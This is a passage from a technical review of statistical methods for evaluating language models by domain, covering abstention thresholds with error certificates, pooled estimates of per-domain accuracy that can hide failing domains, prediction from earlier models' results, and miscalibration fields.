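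This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue and is confidently wrong where the cue fails. For example, a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays can instead learn to recognize the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. The model may then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients. A stricter threshold removes low-confidence answers, including many correct ones, and leaves the confident errors.

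Jones and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the same numbers of right and wrong answers were spread over the groups at random. The worst group did substantially worse under the real thresholds than in this comparison. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. They chose datasets known to contain misleading cues, and the models are much older than current language models, so the effect could be smaller in other settings.

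### How many answers a certificate requires

One solution is to certify each domain separately, which means showing with 95% confidence that its selective risk is at most 10%. The fewest answers are needed when the model makes no errors. If its true risk were just over 10%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be slightly less than 0.9ⁿ. This has to be 5% or lower, so

n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(0.9) = 28.4,

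and the evaluator needs at least 29 answered questions. To certify 50 domains with a 5% chance of any false certificate, the Bonferroni correction allows each domain a 0.1% chance. The minimum then rises to 66. Each error raises it further.

| Wrong answers | Answers needed to certify one domain | Answers needed in each of 50 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 66 |
| 1 | 46 | 89 |
| 2 | 61 | 108 |

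With 20 questions per domain, an evaluator can't certify any domain at this limit. Even if the model answers all 20 correctly, the upper bound on its selective risk is 14% when the evaluator tests one domain and 29% when the evaluator splits the allowance across 50 domains.

Abstaining increases the number of questions needed, because only answered questions count. At an answer rate of 60%, getting 66 answers takes 110 questions per domain, or 5,500 across 50 domains. A good model would also usually need more than the minimum of 66 answers. If its true selective risk is 5%, it has only a 3% chance of getting all 66 right. For an 80% chance of certification, it would need about 180 answers if there were one domain, or about 450 per domain if there were 50.

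### Falling back on larger groups

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, propose a method called HG-CRC that uses larger groups when a domain is too small to certify. It has five steps:

1. Arrange the questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, domains below, and difficulty levels within each domain. Drop any group with fewer than 30 graded questions.
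2. Divide the allowed chance of failure equally among the remaining groups. With a 5% allowance and five groups, each gets 1%.
3. Starting with the smallest groups, try 100 thresholds in each and calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on selective risk for every threshold. Keep the most permissive threshold with a bound of at most 10%. If there is none, the group remains uncertified.
4. Set aside the graded questions that these thresholds allow the model to answer, and repeat step 3 for the larger groups with the rest. The remaining questions tend to be harder, so a threshold based on all the questions would be too lenient.
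5. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest certified group. If the question doesn't pass, try the next larger group, and abstain if it passes none.

The fallback lets the model answer more questions, but it weakens the protection for each domain. The bound for a large group limits only the average error over all the questions that reach it. If the model uses the top group's threshold for questions left over from 50 domains and has a 7% error rate on those it answers, half of its answers in one of those domains could still be wrong. In the running example, every domain has 20 questions, fewer than the minimum of 30. If the tree has no intermediate groups, only the top group remains, and HG-CRC becomes a single global threshold.

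### Results for HG-CRC

Salem and colleagues tested three small open models with a 10% error limit and 95% confidence. The main benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They randomly split the questions in half 500 times, setting thresholds on one half and measuring errors on the other.

| | Accuracy with no abstention | Answer rate, global threshold | Answer rate, HG-CRC | Trials over the limit, global threshold | Trials over the limit, HG-CRC |
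|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 85% | 48% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 70% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 29% | 8% | 9% | 3% |

HG-CRC kept Qwen and Llama under the error limit in every trial, though zero failures in 500 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%. It also lowered Qwen's answer rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 22. ARC has no subject labels, so these results come from grouping questions by difficulty and don't show whether the method keeps errors under the limit in each subject.

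Most of the improvement seems to come from answering fewer questions. At its usual answer rate, the global threshold exceeded the error limit at the worst difficulty level in 70% to 96% of trials. With a threshold strict enough to match HG-CRC's answer rate, this happened in 1% of trials for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama, compared with 1% and 2.2% for HG-CRC. HG-CRC still has the advantage of finding a safe answer rate automatically, since an evaluator wouldn't know in advance how strict to make the global threshold.

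The other benchmark, MMLU-Pro, does have subject labels, but HG-CRC was much less useful there. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong and abstained on nearly all of them. Llama answered about 3% of questions with HG-CRC and 9% with a global threshold, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by an average of 1.4 points. The allowance has to be divided among the many groups, because without that correction the share of MMLU-Pro trials over the limit rose from 0.6% to 14%.

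*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small groups. Its classifier instead abstains only when the data are strong enough to reject both possible fixed predictions for a group, so it doesn't penalize a group for being small. It guarantees that predictions are consistent with the evidence in every group, which is different from limiting the error rate among answers.

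### When the questions or the prompt change

All these certificates depend on new questions coming from the same mix as the graded ones. Salem and colleagues tested what happens when the mix changes. They set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then used a test set in which half the questions were hard. With the global threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never exceeded the limit for Qwen or Llama, and did so in 11% of trials for Gemma.

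This test was partly circular because "hard" meant that the model itself had low confidence, so the researchers repeated it using another model's confidence to define difficulty. The global threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for the separate thresholds, so its high failure rate does not depend on the original definition.

They also examined other changes, using a single threshold for all questions:

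- **Prompt:** When Qwen reasoned step by step, its old threshold gave a selective risk of 20%. A new threshold reduced this to 7% but lowered the answer rate from 67% to 36%. For Llama and Gemma, the same prompt reduced selective risk even with the old threshold.
- **Benchmark:** With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, Llama answered 29% of ARC questions, while Qwen and Gemma answered none. With only 25 graded ARC questions, Llama couldn't be certified from those questions alone, as the minimum of 29 implies. With 500, it answered 70%.
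- **Grading errors:** Reversing 5% of the grades at random lowered Qwen's answer rate from 85% to 57%, and reversing 10% lowered it to 9%. Random mistakes made a good model look worse, so the threshold became stricter.
- **Compression:** Storing the models' weights with 4 bits instead of 16 kept average selective risk under 10%, but reduced Gemma's answer rate from 29% to 6%.

The error limit is harder to meet for groups that weren't used to set the threshold. In one simulation, Zhou and Wang set a threshold on three groups and tested it on three others. With a 10% limit, the Clopper-Pearson threshold failed in 27% of trials, compared with none when all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. They then calculated a threshold for each known group and used the strictest one everywhere. This reduced failures to 1%, but the share of questions answered fell from 62% to 2%. Even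 the strictest threshold has no formal guarantee, because a new group could be harder than all the known ones.

### What the guarantee covers

Salem and colleagues aim for a limit that holds with 95% confidence, and cite *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for the underlying result. But that paper proves a different guarantee, which limits the expected error over all the graded samples an evaluator might have drawn. Suppose a method leads to a selective risk of 5% for nine samples out of ten and 55% for the tenth. Its average risk is 10%, which meets a 10% limit on average, but it exceeds that limit for one sample in ten, twice as often as 95% confidence allows.

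The 2022 proof also requires an error measure that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove correct answers and leave wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends control on average to this case. Its method tightens the limit by an amount that depends on how much the result changes when one example is added or removed. In a test with 1,000 graded images, the adjustment was only 0.6 points.

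*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) keeps the error rate under the limit with high probability by treating each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. Choosing among thresholds is then a multiple comparisons problem. The tests overlap, because a permissive threshold accepts every answer that a stricter one does, and this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Consider four thresholds that accept the 29, 46, 61 and 76 most confident answers and pass with at most zero, one, two and three errors, respectively. If the true risk is just over 10% at every threshold, each has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. An evaluator who picks the most permissive passing threshold would therefore issue a false certificate about twice as often as intended.

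There are at least three valid ways to choose:

- **Divide the allowance among the thresholds.** Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this in their proof, although the algorithm printed in the same paper omits the division. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, fixes its thresholds before looking at any calibration grades and bounds the risk at all of them together.
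- **Test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that this needs no division. A false certificate requires the first unsafe threshold in the order to pass, which has at most a 5% chance.
- **Choose the threshold on separate data.** *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a version that picks a threshold on one set of questions and tests only that threshold on another.

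*COIN* (2025) argues that no correction is necessary because selective risk typically rises as the threshold becomes more permissive. But even if risk always rises this way, that only justifies stopping at the first threshold that fails. It doesn't justify skipping failed thresholds to use a more permissive one that passes, as the four-threshold example shows.

HG-CRC divides the 5% allowance among groups but not among the 100 thresholds in each group, so its proof does not establish the stated guarantee. With five groups, a certificate needs at least 44 answers without an error. Dividing the allowance among the thresholds too would raise that minimum to 88. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would avoid the increase. However, the strictest thresholds often accept too few answers to pass, so the evaluator has to start from one that accepts enough.

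It is unclear how much the gap matters in practice. The global threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of the ARC trials, about twice the nominal 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a Clopper-Pearson bound for a single threshold is valid at any sample size. The missing correction is one possible cause. Another is noise in the test half of the questions, which can push the measured risk above the 10% limit when the true risk is below it. By a rough calculation, this noise could cause up to 9% of trials to exceed the limit even with one threshold fixed in advance.

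A valid guarantee can also be misleading if the method rarely issues a certificate. It limits how often an evaluator gets a false certificate across all samples, including those that lead the model to abstain on everything. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, shows that the share of issued certificates that are false can be as high as

allowed chance of failure ÷ chance of issuing a certificate.

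If a method with a 5% allowance issues certificates for only 5% of samples, all of those certificates could be false. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 graded problems, the method issued a certificate for 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were false. Most of the false certificates were close to correct, with the true risk typically 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms. For example, a certificate for a 10% limit might cover a model with a true selective risk of 11%.

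Balaji also tested a fixed-order method that starts at the smallest number of answers that could pass. With the error limit set at three-quarters of each model's usual error rate, this method raised the average answer rate from 5% to 16% and the share of samples that received certificates from 10% to 28%. The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems each, several times the 20 per domain in the running example.

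## Whether pooling sharpens domain estimates or hides failures

With 20 questions per domain, an evaluator can rarely certify a domain as safe or prove that it is failing. Pooling makes the estimates more precise with the same answers by moving the estimates for unusual domains toward the average, but those are often the domains an evaluator most needs to find.

In the running example, true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Supporters of pooling can point out that domains scoring 10 out of 20 have an average true accuracy of 63%, so a direct estimate of 50% is usually too low. Critics can reply that a domain with a true accuracy of 50% scores 10 out of 20 on average, and a pooled estimate of 63% is then too high. An evaluator sees the score and not the true accuracy, which favors pooling. But the 63% depends on an assumption about how accuracy varies across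 domains, which is hard to check with small samples.

### How a good average can hide bad estimates

In the running example, the pooled estimate gives a weight of 0.56 to the domain's own score and 0.44 to the overall average. For a domain with a true accuracy of 50%, this creates a bias of 13.3 points. It also reduces the noise, from 11.2 points to 6.2. The typical error combines the two:

√(13.3² + 6.2²) ≈ 15 points.

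The direct estimate for the same domain is typically off by 11 points. Pooling therefore makes the estimate for this domain worse, even though it cuts the typical error across all domains from about 9 points to 7.

| True accuracy | Average pooled estimate | Typical error, direct | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 6.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 80% | 80% | 8.9 points | 5.0 points |
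| 70% | 74% | 10.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 60% | 69% | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 50% | 63% | 11.2 points | 14.7 points |
| 40% | 58% | 11.0 points | 18.8 points |

At the low end, the two methods perform equally well at about 60%. If the assumed distribution is right, only about 2% of domains are below that.

But the distribution could easily be wrong. Suppose 45 of the 50 domains have a true accuracy of 83.3% and the other five have 50%. The average is still 80% and the standard deviation still 10 points, so the normal model gives the same estimates as before.

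| | 45 ordinary domains | Five failing domains | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, direct | 8.3 points | 11.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Typical error, pooled | 4.9 points | 14.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Coverage of pooled 95% intervals | 99% | 41% | 93% |

Pooling lowers the overall error by a quarter, but all of the improvement comes from the ordinary domains. In the failing domains, most of the intervals lie entirely above the true accuracy. An evaluator who checked only the last column would miss this, because the intervals overall contain the true value almost as often as they should. A domain that scores 10 out of 20 here has a 98% chance of being one of the five failing domains, so the pooled estimate of 63% is no longer the best guess, even for someone who sees only the score.

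The beta-binomial model does better because its intervals are wider at low accuracy. They contain the true value in about 75% of samples from a failing domain, which is still well short of 95%.

Fogliato and colleagues warn that the intervals they use for pooled estimates guarantee coverage only on average across domains. They also advise evaluators who care about only some of the domains not to choose a method by its average error.

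A biased estimate doesn't necessarily hide a failure, though. When every domain has 20 questions and its estimate is pulled toward the same target, pooling leaves the domains in the same order and only changes which ones fall below a fixed cutoff. Suppose an evaluator flags every domain with an estimate below 70%, which means 13 or fewer correct answers with direct estimates and 12 or fewer with pooled ones. Pooling lowers the chance of flagging a domain with a true accuracy of 50% from 94% to 87%, and the chance of wrongly flagging one with a true accuracy of 80% from 9% to 3%. The evaluator could flag the same domains by using direct estimates with a lower cutoff.

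Pooling can change the ranking of domains when they have different numbers of questions. A domain with 5 of 10 correct gets a pooled estimate of 68%, while one with 120 of 200 correct gets 61%, so the domain with the lower raw score looks better. This is reasonable if the model is, on average, as accurate in small domains as in large ones. If obscure subjects tend to have few questions and low accuracy, pooling will overestimate the model's accuracy in them.

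Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they look for groups of patients in whom a drug doesn't work. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated clinical trials and found that pooled estimates had a lower mean squared error than direct ones in every scenario. Pooling was also better at identifying the group that did not benefit. Models that pooled across all groups at once tended to have the smallest errors, but they had slightly more bias and worse interval coverage than models that pooled within one characteristic, such as age.

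### Experiments from 2024

Two of the main experiments from 2024 looked at demographic groups instead of subject areas. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues studied a system that predicts which diabetes patients will return to the hospital. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, which they divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

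Three pooling methods were substantially more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The researchers' own method, a regression that penalizes large differences between groups, also gave intervals up to 20% narrower. Their coverage was close to the stated level, but this too was an average over groups.

The same paper applies pooling to data on five companies' speech recognition systems, in which Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. The regression moved the estimates for both groups toward the mean. It moved them further when Herlihy and colleagues analyzed the data as 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings, because each group then had far fewer data points. Nobody knows the true error rates in this case, so the results can't show whether pooling removed noise or understated a real disparity.

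*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds each group's estimate from effects shared with other groups, such as everyone of the same age, plus an effect specific to that group. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the estimates toward showing less disparity between groups and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. They urge users to examine the intervals as well as the estimates. Checking the intervals is a partial safeguard at best if they share the bias, as they do in the example above.

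SureMap can also use results from other customers of the same AI model. In one test, a classifier trained on Californian census data predicted incomes in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. Using results from the other places typically halved the error in each place's group estimates, compared with direct estimates. SureMap improved the estimates for 48 of the 50 places and made two worse. A simpler way of using the other places' results improved the estimates for all 50, but usually by less.

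Fogliato and colleagues tested pooling on language models, with domains such as the subjects in MMLU. They drew 1,000 samples from each of more than a dozen question sets and evaluated four small models. On the multiple-choice sets, the mean squared error of pooled estimates was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of a regression that ignored each domain's own score.

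Pooling helped less when every domain had the same number of questions, reducing the mean squared error by 19% with 10 questions per domain, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. At 20 questions, pooling was equivalent to adding about four questions to each domain, compared with 16 in the running example. One likely reason is that real domains differ more than the example assumes. By the formula for the weight, a 16% reduction corresponds to true accuracies that vary by about 20 points around their predicted values.

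BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, was an exception. On its tasks with written answers, the mean squared error was 0.0010 for direct estimates and 0.0016 for pooled ones, so pooling raised the typical error from 3.2 to 4.0 points. Most of the domains were large, which left little noise to remove, and the regression's predictions were off by 14 points. Pooling should therefore have left the direct estimates almost unchanged, but it apparently moved them a little too far, perhaps because the evaluator also has to estimate the weights.

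### Phi-4 on 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues made the most informative comparison, because they added the parts of a pooled estimate one at a time. They used the Phi-4 results described earlier, which include about 27 graded answers in each of the 34 task types.

Each column of the table uses one of the three cheap scores from the earlier comparison. The numbers are typical errors in percentage points.

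| Estimate | Mathematics model | Small general model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pooled toward one average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Adjusted with the cheap score (GREG), then pooled | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Same, with the score's domain average as a predictor | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Same, with a taxonomy of task types | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Pooling alone barely helped, probably because Phi-4's accuracy varies widely across tasks as different as answering difficult science questions and following formatting instructions, so the weight on each domain's own score is close to 1. A weight that high also keeps this kind of pooling from hiding much of a domain's failure. With a weight of 0.95, the estimate for a domain 30 points below average rises by only 1.5 points.

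Most of the improvement came from information about each task type. With the earlier models' results and the taxonomy, the error fell to 5.9 points. Doubling the number of graded answers improved the direct estimates by a similar amount, lowering their error to 5.6 points.

An easily obtained score's value as a predictor depends on more than how well it predicts single answers. The mathematics model and the small general model had almost the same correlation with Phi-4's results on individual questions, but the general model was much more useful for predicting which task types would be hard for Phi-4. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and poorly at following instructions, but Phi-4 did not show this pattern. The taxonomy corrected much of the resulting error because it let the estimates for all the mathematics tasks move away from the prediction together.

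All the methods had average interval coverage between 93% and 95%. These figures, like the errors, are averages over the task types, so a method could still estimate a few types badly.

### Choosing an estimate without knowing the truth

Kawano and colleagues' second experiment used PRISM, the dataset of users' ratings from 1 to 100. This time they randomly sampled about 108 ratings from each of the 63 domains. An AI judge, GPT-5 nano, predicted the ratings for all 68,371 responses for about $6 in total. Its predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with domain averages.

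Direct estimates had a typical error of 2.5 points. Pooling with the judge's scores reduced it to 2.3, and adding a taxonomy reduced it to 1.9. The lowest error, 1.5, came from pooling with the judge's scores and facts about each response, such as its length and whether the user preferred it to the alternatives. Adding the taxonomy to that model raised the error to 1.7. Products that don't ask users to choose between responses would lack the preference data, so they might gain less from pooling.

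In one sample, the best method also narrowed the average interval in the smallest quarter of domains, which had the lowest satisfaction, from 15 points to 7. The researchers therefore see pooling as most useful where monitoring may matter most. That benefit depends on having predictors that account for the lower satisfaction in those domains, because pooling toward a plain average would raise their estimates.

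No single method was best on both datasets, so an evaluator needs a way to choose between them using only the graded sample. Kawano and colleagues developed a validation score for this:

1. Split each domain's graded answers at random into five parts.
2. Calculate the candidate estimate from four parts and compare it with the plain average of the fifth. Do this for each part in turn and average the squared differences.
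3. Subtract the contribution from the random split. With 20 answers in a domain, each part has four, and their average has a standard error of 20 points. Without this step, even a perfect estimate would seem to be off by 20 points.
4. Correct for luck in the sample as a whole. The averages of the five parts center on the sample's average, not the true value. This makes direct estimates look too accurate, because they follow the sample's average, and makes estimates that ignore the grades look too inaccurate.

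The researchers compared this score with two alternatives. One was ordinary cross-validation, which stops after the second step. The other divided the same budget between two separate samples, one to calculate the estimates and one to check them. They repeated the comparison on 100 samples. In the table, a rank agreement of 1 means a method put all seven candidates in the correct order.

| Validation method | True error of the chosen estimate | Rank agreement | Reported error ÷ true error |
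|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 1.54 points | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 points | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 points | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 points | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation selected equally good estimates but gave an error figure four times too large. An evaluator relying on that figure might wrongly conclude that the sample was too small.

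The new score doesn't settle whether pooling hides failures. It adds up errors over all domains, weighted by how often people use them, so a method that badly misjudges a few rarely used domains can still score best. An evaluator could calculate the score for one domain, but with 20 answers it would be very noisy.

### Predicting a new model from earlier ones

Earlier models' results were the best predictor for Phi-4, and some methods rely on them much more heavily. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, use item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. From many models' past answers, they estimate how hard each question is and which abilities it requires. A new model answers a small set of questions, which gives an estimate of its abilities, and the method then predicts its chance of answering each of the others:

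estimated accuracy = (correct answers + sum of predicted chances on unasked questions) ÷ all questions

The final version averages this prediction with the model's accuracy on the questions asked, and gives the prediction less weight when such predictions have been less accurate for other models.

The study used results from 395 models, with about three-quarters of them used to fit the method. With 100 MMLU questions, the method estimated the other models' overall accuracy with an average error of about 2 points and almost never more than 4. It also worked well when the test models were newer than the ones used for fitting.

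This success doesn't necessarily carry over to single domains. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a sample of 100 questions averages fewer than two per subject. An estimate for one subject would come almost entirely from the model's general abilities and from how earlier models did on that subject's questions.

Pooling may give less accurate estimates for specialized models. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models that developers had adapted to fields such as biology, finance and programming. A method that chose questions by matching patterns in earlier models' results became clearly less accurate, while item response theory was only slightly affected. But the test again measured overall accuracy on MMLU, where errors in different domains can cancel. For example, a model adapted to biology might do better in biology and worse in law than predicted.

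Rapid progress is a second risk. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors when capabilities rise quickly, or when a model fails simple questions but answers complicated ones correctly. Zhang and colleagues report a more discouraging result. No such method consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than its predecessors, which is usually the case when a developer tests its strongest model yet.

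Good predictors can make unexpected failures harder to see. When earlier models' results served as the predictor in the running example, the weight on a domain's own 20 answers fell to 0.31. If a domain's true accuracy is 50% and the prediction is 60%, the pooled estimate averages 57% and its typical error is 8 points, compared with 11 for the direct estimate. If the prediction is 80%, because earlier models did well there, the pooled estimate averages 71% and its typical error is 21 points. Such predictors help to find weaknesses that a new model shares with earlier models but can hide new ones.

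The extreme case is a domain with no test questions, where the weight on its own results is zero. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes this problem, in which the prediction has to come from the new model's answers on other tasks and other models' answers on the untested task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on 133 benchmarks and uses disagreement between prediction methods as one sign that a prediction may be unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, since all the methods could miss the same new weakness. Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when estimates for untested domains are reliable.

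Evaluators can also use earlier results without assuming that they predict a new model's answers well. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier results to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly, then favor questions whose outcome is uncertain or would teach them most about the model's abilities. They correct the prediction with the actual answers, weighting each correction by how likely the question was to be chosen. Poor predictions widen the intervals but don't bias the estimate, and with enough questions the intervals still have the right coverage.

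In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer questions than random sampling for an interval of the same width, but they estimated overall accuracy. To get the same protection in each domain, an evaluator would have to correct the prediction with answers from that domain, and 20 answers are too few to rely on a guarantee that holds for large samples.

### Limiting the damage

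One remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, which assigns more probability to domains far from the average. Wolbers and colleagues use one called the regularized horseshoe, which sets a separate limit on how far each group can differ from the average. Most of these limits are tight, but strong evidence that a group is unusual can loosen its limit, so its estimate stays close to its own data.

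As a simpler example, suppose domain accuracies are centered on 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points for 95% of domains and 25 points for the other 5%. The table compares this distribution with a normal distribution that has the same overall standard deviation, 7.4 points, using the same sampling variance throughout.

| Correct answers | Direct estimate | Pooled, normal | Pooled, heavy-tailed |
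|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 68% | 64% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 64% | 46% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 60% | 36% |

The heavy-tailed version treats a score of 6 or 8 as a probable failure and moves it only slightly toward the average. Its estimate differs less from the normal version's at 10, because an ordinary domain could still score that low by bad luck. It moves a score of 12 further toward the average than the normal version does. It therefore protects against hiding severe failures but not moderate ones. The evaluator also has to judge how common severe failures are, and 50 domains with only a few failures provide little evidence about that.

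Another option is to cap how far pooling can move an estimate, for example at one standard error, which is 9 points in the running example. The typical error would then fall from 23 points to 14 for a domain with a true accuracy of 30%, but only from 15 to 13 for a domain at 50%. The cap doesn't require any assumption about how common failures are, and it makes the estimates only slightly less accurate on average because few domains score low enough for it to apply.

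Better predictors also help, by moving the target for a weak domain closer to its true accuracy. They work best when they use information about the new model itself, such as an AI judge's scores of its answers, because earlier models' results can't reveal a weakness those models didn't have. A judge can miss weaknesses too, so a domain that scores far below its prediction deserves a closer look whichever predictor the evaluator uses.

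Evaluators can reveal such cases by reporting direct and pooled estimates together. Wolbers and colleagues recommend routinely adding pooled estimates to charts of each group's results in clinical trials. For a domain with 10 of 20 correct answers, a report could give the direct estimate of 50% (interval 30% to 70%) beside the beta-binomial model's pooled estimate of 63% (interval 47% to 78%). It could also give the probability that true accuracy is below 70%, which is about 81% under that model. A reader who saw only the pooled estimate might not realize how likely the domain is to be failing.

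When the direct and pooled estimates differ widely, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions behind pooling, which is a good reason to ask more questions in that domain. If the model gets 40 of 80 right, the direct estimate is still 50% but the pooled estimate falls to 55%, so the choice between them matters much less.

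## Whether named domains are the right units

Every method of reporting by domain starts from a list of domains, which in the running example is 50 subjects. The evaluator assumes that the model's failures depend on the subject. If they depend instead on something that varies within each subject, such as the number of reasoning steps, every subject can look acceptable while the model gets a large class of questions wrong.

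Suppose each of the 50 domains has 14 short questions, which the model answers with 95% accuracy, and six multi-step questions, which it answers with 45% accuracy. True accuracy is then 80% in every domain, so comparing domains cannot reveal the model's weakness on multi-step questions. Grouping questions by number of steps can, because the accuracy estimate from all 300 multi-step questions has a standard error of only 3 points. A customer whose tax questions all take several steps would get 45% accuracy from a model that scores 80% in tax law.

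### The case for subjects and the evidence against them

The main argument for named subjects is that people make decisions by subject. A firm buys a model for tax work, a regulator writes rules for medical advice, and a company can stop its chatbot from answering legal questions. A contract or a rule about questions that need five look-ups is much harder to write.

Fixing the list of domains before testing also limits how many comparisons an evaluator has to correct for. An evaluator who can define groups after seeing the results can nearly always find one with an alarming error rate.

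*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated models' abilities in 56 subjects and found that most of these abilities were close to a single general ability. In a smaller set of subjects, the models ranked differently. Subject labels therefore add little to most comparisons between models, but dropping them all would hide the differences in that smaller set.

Accuracy can also vary greatly within a subject. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models estimated the probability of outcomes recorded in datasets. Their success varied widely between tasks based on the same dataset, and general expertise in a subject did not explain the differences. The paper concludes that evaluators have to validate a model on each prediction task separately.

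The label "reasoning" is even less informative. According to Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe*, described below, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Similarly, in the finance results described earlier, accuracy fell as the number of linked look-ups rose.

### Miscalibration fields

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar look for groups without using any labels. Their method estimates a miscalibration field, which gives the expected calibration error for each possible input x:

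δ(x) = average of (correct − confidence) over answers to inputs like x

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence contributes +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. If the model is right 65% of the time on such inputs, the average is −0.15, or 15 points of overconfidence. A positive average means underconfidence.

One answer reveals almost nothing about this average, so the method combines the errors on similar inputs:

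estimated δ(x) = sum of (weight × error) ÷ sum of weights

The weight is close to 1 for very similar questions and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. To measure similarity, the researchers take the model's internal state after it reads a question and pass it through a small neural network that outputs 128 numbers. Questions with similar numbers count as neighbors.

They train this network to maximize the average square of the estimated field. In the two-domain example from the first section, the model is 15 points underconfident in domain A and 15 points overconfident in domain B. If each neighborhood mixes the two domains equally, the errors cancel and the average square is zero. If the network separates the domains, the average square rises to 0.15², or 0.0225.

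This goal also rewards fitting noise. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence, but the network places every question far from all the others. Each estimate then depends on a single answer, so it is +0.2 if the answer is right and −0.8 if it is wrong, and the average squared estimate is 0.16. That score comes entirely from noise, yet it is seven times the score for the real difference between domains A and B.

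To prevent this, the researchers penalize the network when the total weight of a question's neighborhood falls below 20. They choose the penalty strength and neighborhood width that most improve the Brier score on separate answers. Estimates for test questions use only the errors on training questions.

The method worked well on artificial data where the true field was known. With 10,000 data points in three clusters, the estimated and true fields had a correlation of 0.95. It also recovered fields that varied smoothly, but did worse when the miscalibration was weak and changed direction over short distances.

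Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 language models on four datasets. Three were multiple-choice tests, and in the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicted which of two responses a person would prefer. For each of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, the researchers split the test questions by whether the model was estimated to be overconfident or underconfident on them, and compared the calibration error in the worse group with the overall error.

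In 18 of the 48 pairs, the error was at least 6 points higher in the worse group. Seven of the 18 came from HH-RLHF, so large gaps were less common on the multiple-choice tests. The paper reports that the worse group contained 41% of test questions on average in these 18 pairs, but the sizes it lists for individual pairs average about 26%. In one pair, the worse group was 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions, which is far too few to measure calibration.

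To check for noise, the researchers shuffled the training labels for six pairs and repeated the procedure 20 times for each. The real gaps were 5 to 14 points, compared with 0 to 6 points for the shuffled data, and the real gap was larger in every pair. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, shuffled labels produced an average gap of 6.3 points, so a gap just above the 6-point cutoff is weak evidence by itself. The researchers did not run this check on the other 42 pairs.

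The hidden groups did not match subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the regions of overconfidence and underconfidence each contained a mix of subjects. When the researchers measured similarity with the model's unmodified internal state, which groups questions largely by subject, they mostly found general overconfidence. With the unmodified version, they found a group with above-average error in 58% of pairs, compared with 80% with the trained version.

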